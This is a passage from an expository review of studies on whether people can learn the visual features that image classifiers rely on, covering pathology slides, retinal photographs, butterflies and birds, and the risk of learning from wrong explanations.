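If each pathologist called about a fifth of the cases widespread, they would agree 68 percent of the time by chance. κ would then be (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.69, which is the value L'Imperio and colleagues found. They cite much lower values, from 0.23 to 0.28, for pathologists using standard slides to judge an established sign, whether a tumor has invaded small vessels.

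The pathologists settled their disagreements together, and the researchers compared the final scores with survival. The table lists hazard ratios, which compare the death rate in each group with the rate among patients without the feature, adjusted for cancer stage.

| Tumor adipose feature | Patients | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 138 | 1 | – |
| One place | 26 | 0.91 | 0.46–1.78 |
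| Several places | 31 | 1.00 | 0.55–1.84 |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 | 1.23–2.85 |

Within four years, 34 of the 63 patients with the widespread feature had died, compared with 60 of the other 195. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, tumor grade and several other factors (a ratio of 1.79). In the table, smaller amounts of the feature made no visible difference, which looks more like a threshold than the dependence on quantity that L'Imperio and colleagues describe, but the two middle groups are too small to tell.

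The pathologists clearly learned to recognize something that predicts survival. It is less certain that they learned exactly what the computer had found, because the study reports how often they agreed with each other but not how often they agreed with the computer, and people who train together can share a misreading. The researchers also did not test whether pathologists predicted survival better with the feature than without it.

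Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes the work as, to the company's knowledge, the first demonstration that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. But the feature may not have been entirely new to pathologists. Some had described a sign of their own, in which tumor cells directly touch fat cells. The meta-analysis *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* reports that this sign overlaps substantially with the feature. The overlap makes it more likely that the feature reflects something real about the disease, but it also makes the case weaker evidence that people can learn features very different from anything they would notice themselves.

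### A sign in the eye that doctors had not noticed

Photographs of the retina are a better test of that. Ophthalmologists look at them every day and had no way of telling a man's from a woman's, but a classifier trained on almost 1.8 million images could tell them apart with an AUC of 0.97. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out which features such classifiers use and then teach them to people.

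The researchers trained their own classifier on a much smaller collection, which reached an AUC of 0.66 on test photographs from one source and 0.73 on those from another. Heat maps highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They also altered real photographs to make the classifier's "male" or "female" response as strong as possible. The "male" versions gained tube-like structures resembling vessels and a sharper disc edge.

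Delavari and colleagues used these pictures only as a source of ideas. They listed 14 differences that the pictures suggested, such as "the area around the disc is darker in men", and measured each one in 100 new photographs. Nine were significant. They measured those nine in another 400 photographs and found five of them again. On average, men's vessels had more branches, more branching points and a greater total length, and they covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the disc was also darker in men.

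These checks show that the differences exist, but not that the classifier uses them. The differences are also small. The photographs of men's eyes had 349 branching points on average and those of women's eyes had 333, but the number varied by more than 50 within each sex. If the counts follow a bell curve, a person who compared a man's eye with a woman's, counted the branching points perfectly and always chose the eye with more would pick the man's about 58 percent of the time.

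In the teaching experiment, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs saw 100 pairs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, and tried to pick the man's. They then trained for about 15 minutes with a short illustrated presentation of the differences and 50 practice pairs, seeing the correct answer after each. Finally, they judged another 100 pairs without feedback. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6 to 65.9 percent and the others' from 52.0 to 66.2 percent.

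The score measures the second outcome, predicting the true label. It can be compared directly with the classifier's AUC, which is also the chance of ranking a man's photograph above a woman's. Delavari and colleagues note that people did about as well as the classifier, which they consider consistent with people having learned all they could from it. But a person and a classifier can both be right two thirds of the time about different photographs. Comparing their answers pair by pair would show whether people had learned to predict the classifier's answers.

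It is also unclear how much of people's accuracy came from the five differences. Someone who used all five perfectly would score about 65 percent if the differences were independent, and probably less because four of them describe the same vessels. People scored slightly more than that. Either the test photographs showed larger differences than the 400 used for checking, or people picked up other signs while practicing. A comparison group that practiced with feedback but never saw the presentation would help separate the effect of the presentation from that of the practice.

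Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage in learning the task. Delavari and colleagues compare this with research on chicken sexing, in which researchers identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to beginners, who quickly did as well as the professionals. In such cases, finding the feature seems to be harder than applying it.

Most of what the best classifiers detect in the retina is still unexplained. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* cites earlier work in which a computer combined measurements of known properties, such as the angles of the vessels and the color around the disc, and reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults, far below the best classifiers' 0.97. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the features responsible as elusive, even with heat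 maps. The rest might be too faint for people to see, or it might be spread over many small differences that nobody could weigh by eye.

The retina task was mainly a proof of concept, since the patient's sex is usually on the chart already. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) have since moved closer to a medical question by looking for differences in diabetic eye disease between men and women.

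### Butterflies, eye scans and birds

*Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) compared people who learned with explanations to people who learned without them, which neither medical study did. It used images of five species of butterfly, three kinds of eye scan (healthy and two diseases) and three Chinese characters. Online participants guessed the class of 20 images. After each guess, some saw only the correct label, while others also saw a trained classifier's heat map for that label flicker over the image. All then classified 20 new images without help.

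The researchers also varied how they chose the teaching images. Some participants saw random ones. Others saw a sequence chosen by a program that models the learner as someone who holds one rule at a time and tends to give it up when an image contradicts it. A rule h gives an image x a score, and the sign of the score is the rule's answer. If the correct label y (+1 or −1) has the opposite sign, the program multiplies the plausibility of the rule by

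1 / (1 + exp(−α·h(x)·y))

With the study's value of α = 0.5, a rule that gives a score of 4 to an image labeled −1 keeps 12 percent of its plausibility. A rule that gives the same image a score of 1, a less confident error, keeps 38 percent. The program picks the images that should leave the learner with the fewest errors. The version with heat maps also favors typical images and heat maps concentrated on a small area.

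The table shows the percentage of new images that people classified correctly, with about 40 people in each group.

| Images | Random, labels only | Random, heat maps | Chosen, labels only | Chosen, heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.2 | 67.3 | 65.0 | 68.3 |
| Eye scans | 51.1 | 62.6 | 64.6 | 72.4 |
| Chinese characters | 47.1 | 58.9 | 51.9 | 46.4 |

The first two columns give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the heat maps. The heat maps raised accuracy by more than 11 points for the scans and the characters but by only 2 points for the butterflies, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Mac Aodha and colleagues suggest that heat maps worked well for the scans because the scans are neatly aligned and have no distracting background.

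The program did badly with the characters. Its fourth teaching image belonged to the same class as the third but looked very different, and most learners got it wrong. Everyone in the group saw the same sequence, so one confusing example may have hindered them all. The researchers then replaced the network's measure of similarity with one based on how people had grouped the characters, and rated the clarity of the heat maps by hand. With these changes, learners scored 65.4 percent, the best result for the characters. A program that chooses examples for people apparently needs to measure similarity the way people see it.

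To tell two similar birds apart, a learner needs to know how they differ, and a heat map shows only where to look. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for finding the differences between two photographs that a classifier labels as different species. The method divides the network's activations for each photograph into a grid, tries replacing every cell of the first grid with every cell of the second, and keeps the swap that most raises the score for the second species. With 7 × 7 grids, that means 49 × 49, or 2,401, trials. It repeats this until the label changes, then shows the learner the regions it swapped, such as the two beaks.

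People who learned from these pairs of regions identified 78.8 percent of test birds correctly, compared with 74.3 percent for people who saw heat maps and 71.1 percent for those who saw only examples and labels. This is the order one would hope for, but the evidence is weak because the difference between the first and last groups was significant only at the 87 percent level, short of the usual 95.

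The experiment in *SCOUT* (2020) produced a larger difference. Learners who saw only the regions that distinguished two kinds of bird reached 95 percent, compared with 77 percent for people who studied whole images and 60 percent for people who saw random regions. The result for random regions shows that hiding most of the picture doesn't help unless the right part remains. In a similar experiment in *Making Heads or Tails* (2022), people learned better when the explanation paired corresponding parts of the two birds, such as their heads.

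All these experiments scored people on the true species, disease or character, so their success does not show that they could predict the classifier's labels. Mac Aodha and colleagues also removed the teaching images that their best available rule misclassified. This makes sense for teaching people to identify butterflies, but it leaves learners little chance to discover where the classifier fails. Researchers could measure both abilities in the same people by adding test images that the classifier gets wrong and scoring each answer against both the true label and the classifier's label.

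### Learning the wrong reason

Teaching works only if people keep what they learned once the explanations are gone. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), explanations considerably improved how well people classified images while working with an AI system, but did not notably help them when they later worked without it. This seems to conflict with the butterfly and bird experiments. One possible reason is that people who already have the system's answer feel less need to work out a rule, whereas learners in the butterfly experiment had to guess the answer before they saw the explanation.

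Incorrect explanations can also make people worse at a task, including when they later do it alone. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) found this in a study of 160 people who classified buildings by architectural style. The study compared people who received no help, an AI system's advice alone, advice with correct explanations, or advice with incorrect explanations.

A correct classification can make a bad explanation more convincing. Suppose the system correctly calls a church Gothic but gives its round arches as the reason. The learner gets this building right and has no reason to doubt the explanation, but will later call Romanesque churches Gothic because they have round arches.

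Baer and colleagues point out that the results of experiments on people working with an AI system may reflect changes in trust rather than in understanding. Testing people without the system largely avoids this problem because they receive no advice. But such a test measures how well they know architecture, not the classifier. If someone learned a rule that was false of Gothic churches but correctly described the classifier, their score would fall even though they understood the classifier better.

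Researchers who infer features from pictures run a considerable risk of teaching a wrong reason. Of the 14 differences that Delavari and colleagues inferred from their heat maps and altered photographs, nine failed one of the two checks on new images. Some of the nine may be real but too small to detect. Still, if the researchers had taught the ophthalmologists these differences without checking them first, most of what they taught would have been unsupported.
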